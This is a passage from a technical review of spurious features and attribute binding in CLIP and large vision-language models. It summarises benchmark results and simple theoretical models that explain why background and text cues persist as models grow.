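They also proved how few combinations a model would need if its image vectors were exact sums of one vector per property. Such a model can work out a blue sphere that it has never seen:

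v(blue sphere) = v(blue cube) + v(red sphere) − v(red cube)

Under this assumption, and if the property vectors are sufficiently independent, seeing each colour and each shape in two combinations is enough. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, that means 200 combinations out of 10,000. In the experiments, however, networks needed far more combinations to learn such sums. When the training data covered between a quarter and three quarters of the possible combinations, the network's features contained enough information for a classifier trained on every combination to identify both properties, but the network itself was right on only 60% to 80% of the unseen combinations.

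These experiments used images of single objects, and a plain sum stops working when there are two. The vector for a red cube and a blue sphere would be

v(red) + v(cube) + v(blue) + v(sphere)

which is also the vector for a blue cube and a red sphere. A sum is a bag of words. So the structure that lets a model recognise a new combination can't, by itself, tell it which colour belongs to which object.

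### Is binding missing, or only mismatched?

CLIP's vectors hold more than such a sum. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, examined the image encoder and the text encoder separately. They used computer-generated scenes, including PUG:SPARE, a set they made with two animals of different colours in each picture. For each kind of animal, they trained a linear classifier to predict its colour from CLIP's vector, such as the lion's colour in a picture of a red zebra and a blue lion. The test scenes contained combinations that were not in the classifiers' training data.

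A bag-of-words vector would reveal that the picture contains red and blue but not which one the lion has, so it would allow about 50% accuracy. The results for three of OpenAI's CLIP models were far higher, even though the same models guessed when they had to match images to captions:

| Model | Colour read from image | Colour read from caption | Right caption chosen | Right caption chosen after a linear map |
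| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B/32 | 90% | 99% | 51% | 93% |
| ViT-B/16 | 92% | 99% | 50% | 92% |
| ViT-L/14 | 95% | 100% | 50% | 94% |

Larger models held slightly more binding information in their image vectors, but none of it affected how they matched images to captions. On a second dataset, CLEVR, which shows coloured cubes, spheres and cylinders, the share of correct captions rose with model size from 49% to 54% to 58%. This rise is probably noise, because the same unmodified models scored 52%, 50% and 49% on the much larger part of CLEVR that the team set aside for training.

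A visual search test gave a similar result. The images contained many green spheres and red cubes, and half of the images also contained one red sphere. A linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors detected the red sphere with more than 80% accuracy in scenes with up to 35 objects, while zero-shot classification with captions stayed at chance.

The linear map in the last column of the table is a matrix A that changes only the caption's vector before the comparison:

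score = image vector · (A × caption vector)

Koishigarina and colleagues trained A with swapped captions as hard negatives and kept both encoders frozen. For ViT-B/32, A has about 262,000 parameters, compared with 151 million in the whole model. Because this small change recovers the binding, they conclude that the encoders already represent it, but in ways that don't line up with each other. Their explanation, as given above, is that the contrastive loss gives CLIP no reason to align this information.

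One of their controls is less convincing. They trained encoders only to name the colours in a scene, without linking them to objects, and expected binding to be absent. In CLEVR, where the two objects can share a colour, perfect colour information alone would allow about 56% accuracy. The classifiers reached 66% on these encoders' image vectors and 85% on their text vectors. Encoders apparently retain some binding even when their training doesn't require it, so a linear classifier can detect information that the model never needed.

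The team also trained the map without hard negatives, and it worked about as well on CLEVR. CLEVR has only three shapes and eight colours, so an ordinary batch probably already contains captions with the colours swapped. Such captions are rare in COCO, and there the hard negatives improved the results. For ViT-B/32, the original CLIP scored 62% on SugarCrepe's swapped captions, compared with 69% for the map trained without hard negatives and 74% for the map trained with them.

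That is still about 25 points below people, and misalignment may not be the only reason. As the number of objects in the CLEVR scenes increased from two to ten, the colour classifiers' accuracy fell from about 90% to about 60% for images but stayed above 80% for captions. In crowded photographs, the image vector may lack some of the binding information, and no change to the caption's vector could recover it.

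## Does adding a large language model remove the dependencies?

Connecting an image encoder to a large language model reduces some spurious dependencies and adds others. Larger language models are usually less affected by misleading objects and text, even when the encoder stays the same. But a language model has learned what is normally true of familiar things, and it often gives the usual answer when the image shows something else.

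### Two ways for a spurious feature to reach the answer

A typical large vision-language model has a vision encoder, a language model, and a connector. The connector is usually a small network that converts the encoder's vectors into the same form as the language model's word inputs.

A vision-language model can inherit a spurious dependency from its image encoder. If the encoder represents a cow on a beach mostly as a beach, the language model receives little information about the cow. The language model can also add a dependency. It has learned from text that chickens have two legs, so it may answer "two" when a picture shows a three-legged chicken. A better encoder would help with inherited dependencies but perhaps not with those the language model adds.

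### Images that CLIP gets wrong

*MM-SpuBench* (2024) tests whether an encoder's errors carry over to the full model. The researchers ran OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels on several image collections and kept images it misclassified. For ObjectNet photos, for example, the right class had to rank between sixth and tenth among CLIP's guesses. The cutoff at tenth was meant to exclude mislabelled or unrecognisable images. GPT-4V then compared the right class with CLIP's wrong guesses and wrote 2,400 questions, each with one right answer and three misleading ones. One question asks about a boot held over a bathroom sink, and its wrong options include a container for liquids.

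| Model | Language model | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA 1.6 | Mistral 7B | 32.6% |
| LLaVA 1.6 | Vicuna 13B | 50.1% |
| LLaVA 1.6 | Yi 34B | 74.7% |
| InternVL | InternLM2 20B | 77.0% |
| GPT-4V | not public | 80.9% |

The LLaVA models use the same CLIP encoder that failed on these images, yet the largest one answered three quarters of the questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. As on SCAM, the encoder's vectors evidently held more information about the object than CLIP's own classification used. However, choosing among four options is much easier than choosing among hundreds of classes.

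The test has no matching images without the misleading cue, so it can't separate resistance to spurious features from general ability. The 7B model scores close to chance and may just be bad at this kind of question.

The researchers support the idea of inherited errors with a mathematical argument. It assumes that misleading attributes are strongly tied to particular answers in images but only weakly in text, because text is more varied. The assumption seems wrong for facts that text repeats constantly, such as the number of legs on a chicken.

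### A chicken with three legs

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested such facts by changing one detail in pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. They then asked neutral questions such as how many legs an animal has. Their five models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. These are their average results on the test:

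| Task | Correct answers | Answers that match the usual pattern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legs on animals with an extra leg | 2.1% | 94.1% |
| Parts of car and shoe logos | 6.1% | 93.0% |
| Stars or stripes on flags | 9.3% | 88.9% |
| Pieces on a chess or xiangqi board | 26.3% | 67.9% |
| Rows and columns of game boards | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| Optical illusions | 50.9% | 49.1% |
| Marks in one odd cell of a patterned grid | 22.4% | 43.5% |

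Average accuracy is 17.05% overall, but the illusions raise it because they are yes-or-no questions that guessing would get half right. Without the illusions and the grids, the average is about 9%. The pictures were clear, since people who saw the altered animals for two seconds counted the legs correctly 93.75% of the time.

Removing the background, or cropping the picture to the relevant part, raised average accuracy to 38.1%. The rest of the picture apparently triggers the usual answer by making the subject recognisable. The expectation doesn't have to come from text. The team invented the patterns in the grids, yet when models miscounted the odd cell, more than half of their answers fitted the pattern of the surrounding cells.

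Reasoning before answering helped only a little. Accuracy rose to about 40% as the reasoning got longer and then fell, though models may also reason longer about harder questions. Giving o4-mini tools to crop and enlarge images raised its accuracy from 23.2% to 25.1%. It used the tools for only 30% of the questions, and its accuracy on those averaged 51.6%. The model chose when to use the tools, so this doesn't show how accurate it would be if it used them for every question.

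Size didn't help either, judging by two pairs of open models:

| Model | Correct answers | Answers that match the usual pattern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pixtral 12B | 12.2% | 59.0% |
| Pixtral Large, 124B | 13.6% | 72.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 16.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 13.9% | 67.9% |

Vo and colleagues conclude that models with more knowledge are more biased. But accuracy hardly changed, so the models differ mainly in the kind of mistake they make. A small model that miscounts more or less at random will give the animal's usual number of legs less often than a large model that recognises the animal, even though the small model examines the legs no more carefully.

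To find out which part of the model causes the errors, the team examined LLaVA-OneVision-S, which combines a SigLIP encoder with a language model of only 0.5 billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers to tell four-legged from five-legged mammals using the vectors at different stages:

| Stage | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Output of the encoder | 95.3% |
| After the connector | 91.2% |
| Last layer of the language model | 89.1% |
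| The model's own answer | 49.7% |

The full model answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals. The team concludes that the language model overrides what the encoder detects. The last layer still contains this information, but the model seems not to use it for the answer.

The classifiers may also have detected traces of the image generator that added the fifth leg. The full model told four plain rectangles from five with only 65.5% accuracy, so part of its problem is poor counting. This experiment tested one very small model, and larger ones may lose the information at a different stage.

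### Errors that GPT-4o made on ordinary questions

Altered logos and five-legged dogs are rare in practice. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for spurious features in questions about ordinary images:

1. They collected 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly in four existing tests.
2. GPT-4o picked out 1,717 errors that a spurious feature could explain, and people confirmed 194 of them. In one case, an umbrella might make a model answer that it is raining although the sun is shining.
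3. For each error, an image generator made ten pictures with the misleading feature and ten without it.
4. The team kept a case if the feature lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max by at least 30 points.

This left 124 cases. The table shows accuracy on the original questions, on the generated pictures with the misleading feature, and on randomly chosen questions from the same four tests:

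| Model | Original questions | Generated pictures | Random questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 31.5% | 38.1% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 33.9% | 42.8% | 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 21.8% | 23.4% | 73.6% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |

Guessing would score 40.7%. GPT-4o's low score on the original questions means little, because the team chose questions that the model had answered incorrectly. The comparison on the generated pictures is fairer, although GPT-4o also helped select those.

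The larger Llama model did better than the smaller one on random questions but worse when a misleading feature was present. For Qwen, size made almost no difference. With only 124 cases, differences of a few points could be chance, but the results show no sign that more parameters solved the problem. GPT-4o did much better than GPT-4o mini on the generated pictures, but OpenAI hasn't published how the two differ in size or training.

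### When the text contradicts the image

A language model can also be misled by text that comes with the question. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, gave ten models an image, a question and a short description that GPT-4o had written to support a wrong answer. The prompt warned that the text might contain errors. They measured

text preference = text answers / (text answers + image answers)

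counting only questions for which the model gives different answers from the text alone and from the image alone. If a model follows the text 60 times, follows the image 20 times and gives some other answer 20 times, its text preference is 60 / 80, or 75%. These are results on general questions about photographs:

| Model | Accuracy without the text | Accuracy with the wrong text | Text preference |
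| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 79.5% | 28.7% | 85.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 13B | 81.0% | 37.6% | 74.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 83.0% | 42.9% | 67.6% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 85.5% | 50.8% | 29.2% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 70.8% | 27.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9% | 68.2% | 9.6% |

Text preference fell as LLaVA's language model grew, although accuracy without the text hardly changed. The drop was smaller on questions about scanned documents, from 87.8% to 82.7%, and even the 34B model answered only 15.1% correctly when given the wrong text. Qwen2-VL with 7 billion parameters was less influenced by the text than LLaVA with 34 billion, so differences in training or design can matter more than size.

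Deng and colleagues suggest that the cause is an imbalance in the training data. For a model trained on N text-only examples and M examples with images, their upper bound on the error for image questions includes the term N / (N + M) · ε, where ε measures the conflict between the two kinds of data. The corresponding term for text-only questions is M / (N + M) · ε. With 99 text-only examples for every example with an image, ε is multiplied by 0.99 for image questions and by 0.01 for text-only questions. This is only a possible explanation, because an upper bound doesn't show how large the actual errors are.

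### Newer models

The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and later models may do much better. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) used edited images to test GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and two sizes of Qwen3-VL, which are also 2025 models. The effect of size varied with the type of question:

| Questions about edited images | Qwen3-VL 8B | Qwen3-VL 32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether something is present | 31.9% | 74.4% |
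| Counting | 14.8% | 13.0% |
| Fashion | 32.5% | 27.3% |
| Industry | 51.7% | 53.6% |
| Medicine | 27.2% | 33.1% |

GPT-5 scored 93.2% on counting questions about the unedited images and 15.1% on the edited ones. On the test by Vo and colleagues, it counted chess pieces correctly 84.7% of the time but the legs of altered animals 4.8% of the time.

*CounterCount* (2026) extends this kind of test to 2026 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and several sizes of Gemma 4, using 554 pairs of normal and altered images. It turns reasoning off by default, so a low score wouldn't show how the models perform when they reason before answering.

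### Encoder, language model or training data?

The best evidence that the language model matters comes from the LLaVA models. With the same encoder, a larger language model improved results on *MM-SpuBench*, on the misleading descriptions and on SCAM's sticky notes. But the LLaVA versions use different language models, so the gain may not come from size alone.

The encoder's contribution is harder to isolate. InternVL did slightly better than the largest LLaVA model despite having a smaller language model. Its developers had scaled up the vision encoder, but they had also changed how it connects to the language model, and either change could explain the result.

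Training data has the clearest effect, because several teams changed it while keeping the model the same. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-NeXT 7B on only 1,000 examples, which included misleading, helpful and irrelevant texts. Accuracy with misleading text rose from 28.7% to 71.3%, a far larger gain than from using a language model almost five times as large. Accuracy without text fell by only two points.

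Yang and colleagues tested whether training on some spurious features helps with others. They fine-tuned two models on most of their cases and tested them on cases with different features:

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 11B, new features | Qwen 7B, new features | Llama 11B, random questions | Qwen 7B, random questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41.6% | 35.2% | 73.4% | 81.2% |
| Original questions | 59.2% | 45.6% | 66.5% | 81.4% |
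| Generated pictures | 80.0% | 78.4% | 56.8% | 67.2% |
| Generated pictures and random questions | 71.2% | 64.8% | 64.7% | 74.5% |

The team concludes that models can learn a general skill of paying attention to the whole scene. But the most tempting answer was wrong in every training example, so the models may instead have learned to avoid tempting answers. That would also explain why they got worse at random questions, where the tempting answer is often right.

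Ordinary training doesn't necessarily help. *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs* (2025) reports that training Qwen2.5-VL as a whole lowered its accuracy on these cases by almost 3 points. Training a separate reasoning model and using Qwen2.5-VL only to perceive the image raised accuracy by 7.5 points.

For counting, training a model to point at each object helped more than size. Moondream, which has 2 billion parameters and counts by listing the positions of objects, scored 33.3% on the test by Vo and colleagues, higher than any of the five commercial models in their main comparison. Molmo 72B, which can also point, counted the legs of altered animals correctly 90.1% of the time when it pointed.

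None of these studies trained every combination of several encoders and several sizes of the same language model on the same data. Without such an experiment, it isn't possible to tell how much of the best commercial models' advantage comes from each part, especially since their developers rarely publish the details.

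## Why do some spurious features fade while others persist?

A spurious feature matters less when it is less correlated with the right answer in the training data, or when a model gets better at recognising the object itself. More images from the same source don't weaken that correlation, although they may improve recognition. A larger model may also get better at detecting the spurious feature and rely on it more.

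### A small illustrative model

Suppose a classifier has to tell cows (y = +1) from camels (y = −1) with two measurements. The first, x, summarises what the animal looks like. It is normally distributed with mean yμ and variance σ², so a small σ means good recognition. The second, s, is the background, with +1 for grass and −1 for sand, and it agrees with y with probability p. If cows and camels are equally common, and x and s are independent for a given animal, the best predictor's log-odds for "cow" are

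log-odds = 2μx/σ² + s · ln(p/(1 − p))

The first term comes from the ratio of the two normal curves, and the second from the odds that the background matches the animal. The answer is "cow" if the sum is positive. Real networks use many more features and classes, so this model is only an illustration.

Take a typical cow (x = 1) on sand, with μ = 1, σ = 1 and p = 0.95. The animal contributes 2 and the sand −2.94, so the sum is −0.94 and the probability of "cow" is only 28%. The last column of the table gives the accuracy on all animals with the wrong background, which is Φ(μ/σ − wσ/(2μ)), where w is the background's weight and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution:

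| Change | Animal's contribution | Background's weight | Probability of "cow" | Accuracy on wrong backgrounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2 | 2.94 | 28% | 32% |
| 1,000 times as many images, same mix | 2 | 2.94 | 28% | 32% |
| More varied backgrounds (p = 0.7) | 2 | 0.85 | 76% | 72% |
| Better recognition (σ = 0.5) | 8 | 2.94 | 99% | 90% |

If 950 of 1,000 training images have the usual background, the estimated probability p of that background is 0.95. With 950,000 of a million images, the estimate is still 0.95, only more precise.

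More varied data reduce the weight only if they break this particular pairing, which adding sketches of cows on grass would not do.

Better recognition helps most in this example, but it doesn't change the background's weight. If the cow is half hidden and x is only 0.3, the animal contributes 2.4 even at σ = 0.5, and the answer is again "camel".

Training does not push a model to drop the cue. With σ = 1 and p = 0.95, the best predictor is right on 96% of images like those in the training data, while the best predictor that ignores the background is right on 84%. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a similar trade-off for regression models, where relying on a spurious feature can lower the error on test data that resemble the training data.

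### When a larger model detects the cue better

The small model assumes that the classifier always detects the cue, which is reasonable for grass but not for small writing. Suppose that a word in the image agrees with the object with probability p = 0.95, and that the model reads it correctly with probability r. What the model reads then agrees with the object with probability

q = r·p + (1 − r)(1 − p)

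A poor reader with r = 0.6 has q = 0.59 and gives the word a weight of 0.36. A good reader with r = 0.99 has q = 0.94 and gives it a weight of 2.77. With μ = σ = 1, better reading raises accuracy on ordinary images from 85% to 95% but lowers accuracy on images with a misleading word from 83% to 36%.

Larger models usually recognise objects better too. If σ also falls to 0.8, the good reader's accuracy on misleading images is 56%, still below the poor reader's 83%. If σ falls to 0.5, the good reader's accuracy is 91%. So a larger model can be easier or harder to mislead, depending on how much its reading and its object recognition each improve.

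### Does CLIP's loss weaken the background?

The small model describes the best possible predictor, whatever the training objective. Two theoretical studies analyze CLIP's contrastive loss on nearly the same kind of data, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Both assume linear encoders, a simplified version of the loss, an almost perfect correlation between background and label, and an object feature that varies more than the background.

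Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, show that the similarity between an image and the prompt for "cow" is then approximately

(1 + σ²) · x + (2p − 1) · b

b is the background's signal, which averages +1 for grass and −1 for sand, and μ is 1. CLIP's weight on the animal grows with σ², whereas the best predictor's weight shrinks. This is because CLIP has to match each photograph of a cow to its own caption, so it benefits from differences between cows that are noise to an ordinary classifier.

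When σ = 1 and p is close to 1, images of cows on sand get an average score of 2 − 1 = 1, and CLIP classifies 69% of them correctly. An ordinary classifier gets at most a third of them right if the background signal has very little noise.

In the theorem that accompanies CounterAnimal, Wang and colleagues assume a stronger background signal because backgrounds fill much of an image. The mean of this signal must be at least 1 + σ²/2, or 1.5 when σ = 1. The background's strength affects both the weight that CLIP learns and the image itself, so it contributes about 1.5² = 2.25 against the animal's 2. CLIP then misclassifies slightly more than half of the cows on sand. The theorem guarantees an error of at least about 50%.

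The two results are therefore compatible. They differ mainly in the assumed strength of the background relative to the object, which neither study measured for web images.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the CLIP objective gives no additional robustness over ordinary supervised training. But their theorem covers only CLIP's error, so this comparison rests on an experiment. They built ColoredCOCO, which has nine object classes, each with its own background colour in 80% of its training images. They fine-tuned pretrained CLIP models on it, either with CLIP's loss or as ordinary classifiers, and tested them on images with other background colours. CLIP's loss gave no real advantage, whether the captions named only the object or the background colour as well. An idealised text encoder didn't help either.

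The captions in this test were templates such as "a photo of" followed by the class name. In the theory of Xue and colleagues, CLIP's advantage depends on captions that describe how individual objects vary, such as a cow's colour or posture. Describing the background makes almost no difference. If captions never mention this variation in the object, the 69% in the example falls to 50%. So both theories predict little benefit from these templates, and the experiment doesn't show what richer captions would do.

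Xue and colleagues describe a second way CLIP can separate a cue from an object. If every picture labelled "tree" shows green leaves, a classifier can't learn to separate trees from the colour green. But a picture of a wolf may have a bare tree behind it, and if the caption mentions the tree, CLIP can learn that trees aren't always green.

In their model there are 2m classes, the spurious feature is α times as strong as the real one, and features appear in the pictures of other classes at a fraction β of their usual strength. CLIP classifies every test image correctly if

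β²m > α²(1 + β)/(1 − β) − 1 + β²

For α = 10 and β = 1/3, m has to exceed about 1,800, or roughly 3,600 classes, and an ordinary classifier then reaches at most 60% accuracy. The number of images doesn't appear in the condition because the theorem assumes that the training data already contain every combination of features. The result depends instead on how many kinds of scene show the features apart from each other and on whether captions mention them. With m = 5,000, CLIP is right on at most half of the images unless captions mention each of these other features at least 36% of the time.

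The evidence from real images is weaker. Xue and colleagues trained small networks on top of frozen encoders, using COCO and Conceptual Captions. Training with CLIP's loss gave more robustness relative to standard accuracy than training on class labels did, and replacing the captions with labels removed some of the gain. But the CLIP-style models had lower standard accuracy, so they were about as accurate on the shifted tests as the label-trained models. Fang's and Feuer's teams, who trained whole image encoders, found little or no benefit from captions.

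### When more parameters hurt rare groups

In the small model, a larger network can do harm only by detecting the cue better, but memorisation is another possible cause. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of different sizes, weighting the rare groups more heavily so that each group counted equally. One task was to recognise blonde hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which few blonde people are men. The narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%. The widest networks fitted the training data perfectly and had lower average error, but their worst-group errors were above 60%. On Waterbirds, the best small network had a worst-group error of 26.6%, while networks large enough to fit every training image had at least 42.4%.

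Their explanation is that a model with enough parameters can fit every training image by memorising the exceptions, and that training favours solutions with less to memorise. Suppose there are 3,000 images, 90% of which have the expected background (p = 0.9). A model that relies on the background has to memorise the other 300. If σ = μ, a model that relies on the animal has to memorise about 480 images in which x points the wrong way, so training favours the background. If σ = μ/2, that number falls to about 70, and training favours the animal.

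In simulations, larger models did worse on the rare groups only when the common groups were large enough and the spurious feature was clear enough relative to the real one. Giving rare groups more weight doesn't help a model that already fits every image, because the same images remain exceptions. Discarding images from the common groups does help. On CelebA, a large model trained on a balanced 3.4% of the images had a worst-group error of 15.1%, lower than any model trained on the full set.

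These results probably don't carry over directly to web-scale pretraining. Developers don't usually weight web images by group, since nobody has labelled the groups. CLIP also seems unlikely to fit its training data perfectly, because it would have to match hundreds of millions of images to their noisy captions. CLIP's ViT-B/32 model has about 151 million parameters, fewer than the 400 million image-caption pairs it learned from.

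Without the extra weight on rare groups, Sagawa and colleagues found high worst-group error at every model size, about 44% on Waterbirds and above 50% on CelebA. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) tested this ordinary kind of training more widely and found that larger models didn't do worse on rare groups. On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet-152 had about 18% lower worst-group error than a pretrained ResNet-18, but models trained from scratch didn't improve with size. Size had no clear effect on the two CelebA tasks, even with pretraining.

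Memorisation is more likely to do harm when developers fine-tune a large pretrained model on a few thousand labelled images. Even then, results on Waterbirds suggest that good pretrained features can outweigh this harm.

### Cues that are easier to learn

The small model also assumes that training finds the best predictor. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) shows that it often doesn't. The researchers distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They also measure how much more a network relies on a shortcut than the best predictor would.

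Networks can rely on a shortcut because its signal is strong, even when another feature is more reliable. In one experiment, the real feature was right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut's signal was 64 times as strong. The networks relied on the shortcut more than the best possible predictor would, and this bias grew with depth. Linear models showed little bias. In images where the colours of a circle and a square indicated the class, a ResNet-18 relied more on the larger shape's colour even when it was less reliable, which may be why backgrounds have so much influence. These were small networks trained on a few thousand artificial examples, so the effect of depth may not apply to CLIP.

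*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut becomes more available as its correlation with the label rises. Breaking up a common pairing of shortcut and label may therefore help in two ways, by making the shortcut less reliable and harder to learn.

The number of images can also matter in a way the small model leaves out. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a real feature that depends on a combination of two inputs, neither of which is informative alone. A sample that would otherwise be large enough to learn this feature is too small when a simple cue also predicts the label. More images from the same source could therefore reduce reliance on the cue by letting the network learn the real feature.

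The optimiser, the rule that updates a network's weights, can also affect how much the network relies on spurious features. In *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), a network trained with plain stochastic gradient descent relied heavily on a simple spurious feature, while one trained on the same data with Adam, another common optimiser, relied more on the real feature, which was more complex.

### Comparing the model with the measurements

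For backgrounds, the small model correctly predicts the direction of change but overestimates how much the gap shrinks. Training on five times as many LAION images hardly changed the gap on CounterAnimal, while larger models had smaller gaps. In the small model, the accuracies of the LAION-2B ViT-B/16, 73.2% on common backgrounds and 53.2% on uncommon ones, correspond to μ/σ = 0.35 and a background weight of 0.19. The higher accuracies of ViT-bigG/14 correspond to a μ/σ of about 0.95. With the same background weight, the gap would have fallen from 20 points to about 5, but it was 10.6.

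This calculation is rough because it applies a two-class model to a 1,000-class test. One likely reason for the mismatch is that photographs with uncommon backgrounds are harder to classify for reasons unrelated to the cue, which adds to the gap. Larger models may also detect backgrounds better, as in the example with written words.

The effects of patch size fit the model better. Smaller patches make small objects easier to recognise and small words easier to read. This would explain why they reduced background errors for small objects but made most CLIP models easier to mislead with text. Filtering by CLIP score probably raises p for written words, and it made models more sensitive to text. For word order, p is close to 1 because ordinary batches almost never contain a reordered caption.

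The model is less useful for explaining how parameter count affects typographic sensitivity. ViT-bigG/14 reads text in images better than the smaller LAION-2B models with the same patch size, yet it is misled by text less than most of them are. The model can account for this if object recognition improved even more than reading did. But it could account for the opposite result just as well, so it can't predict which cues a larger network will rely on unless someone measures both reading and object recognition first.

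It also doesn't account for the loss or the architecture. Westerhoff and colleagues found that, among models trained on the same captioned images, SigLIP models averaged 75.8% on the photographs with sticky notes and CLIP models averaged 69.0%, although the models may differ in more than the loss. OpenAI's vision transformers averaged 43.6% and its ResNets 35.8%, although both were trained on the same 400 million image-caption pairs.
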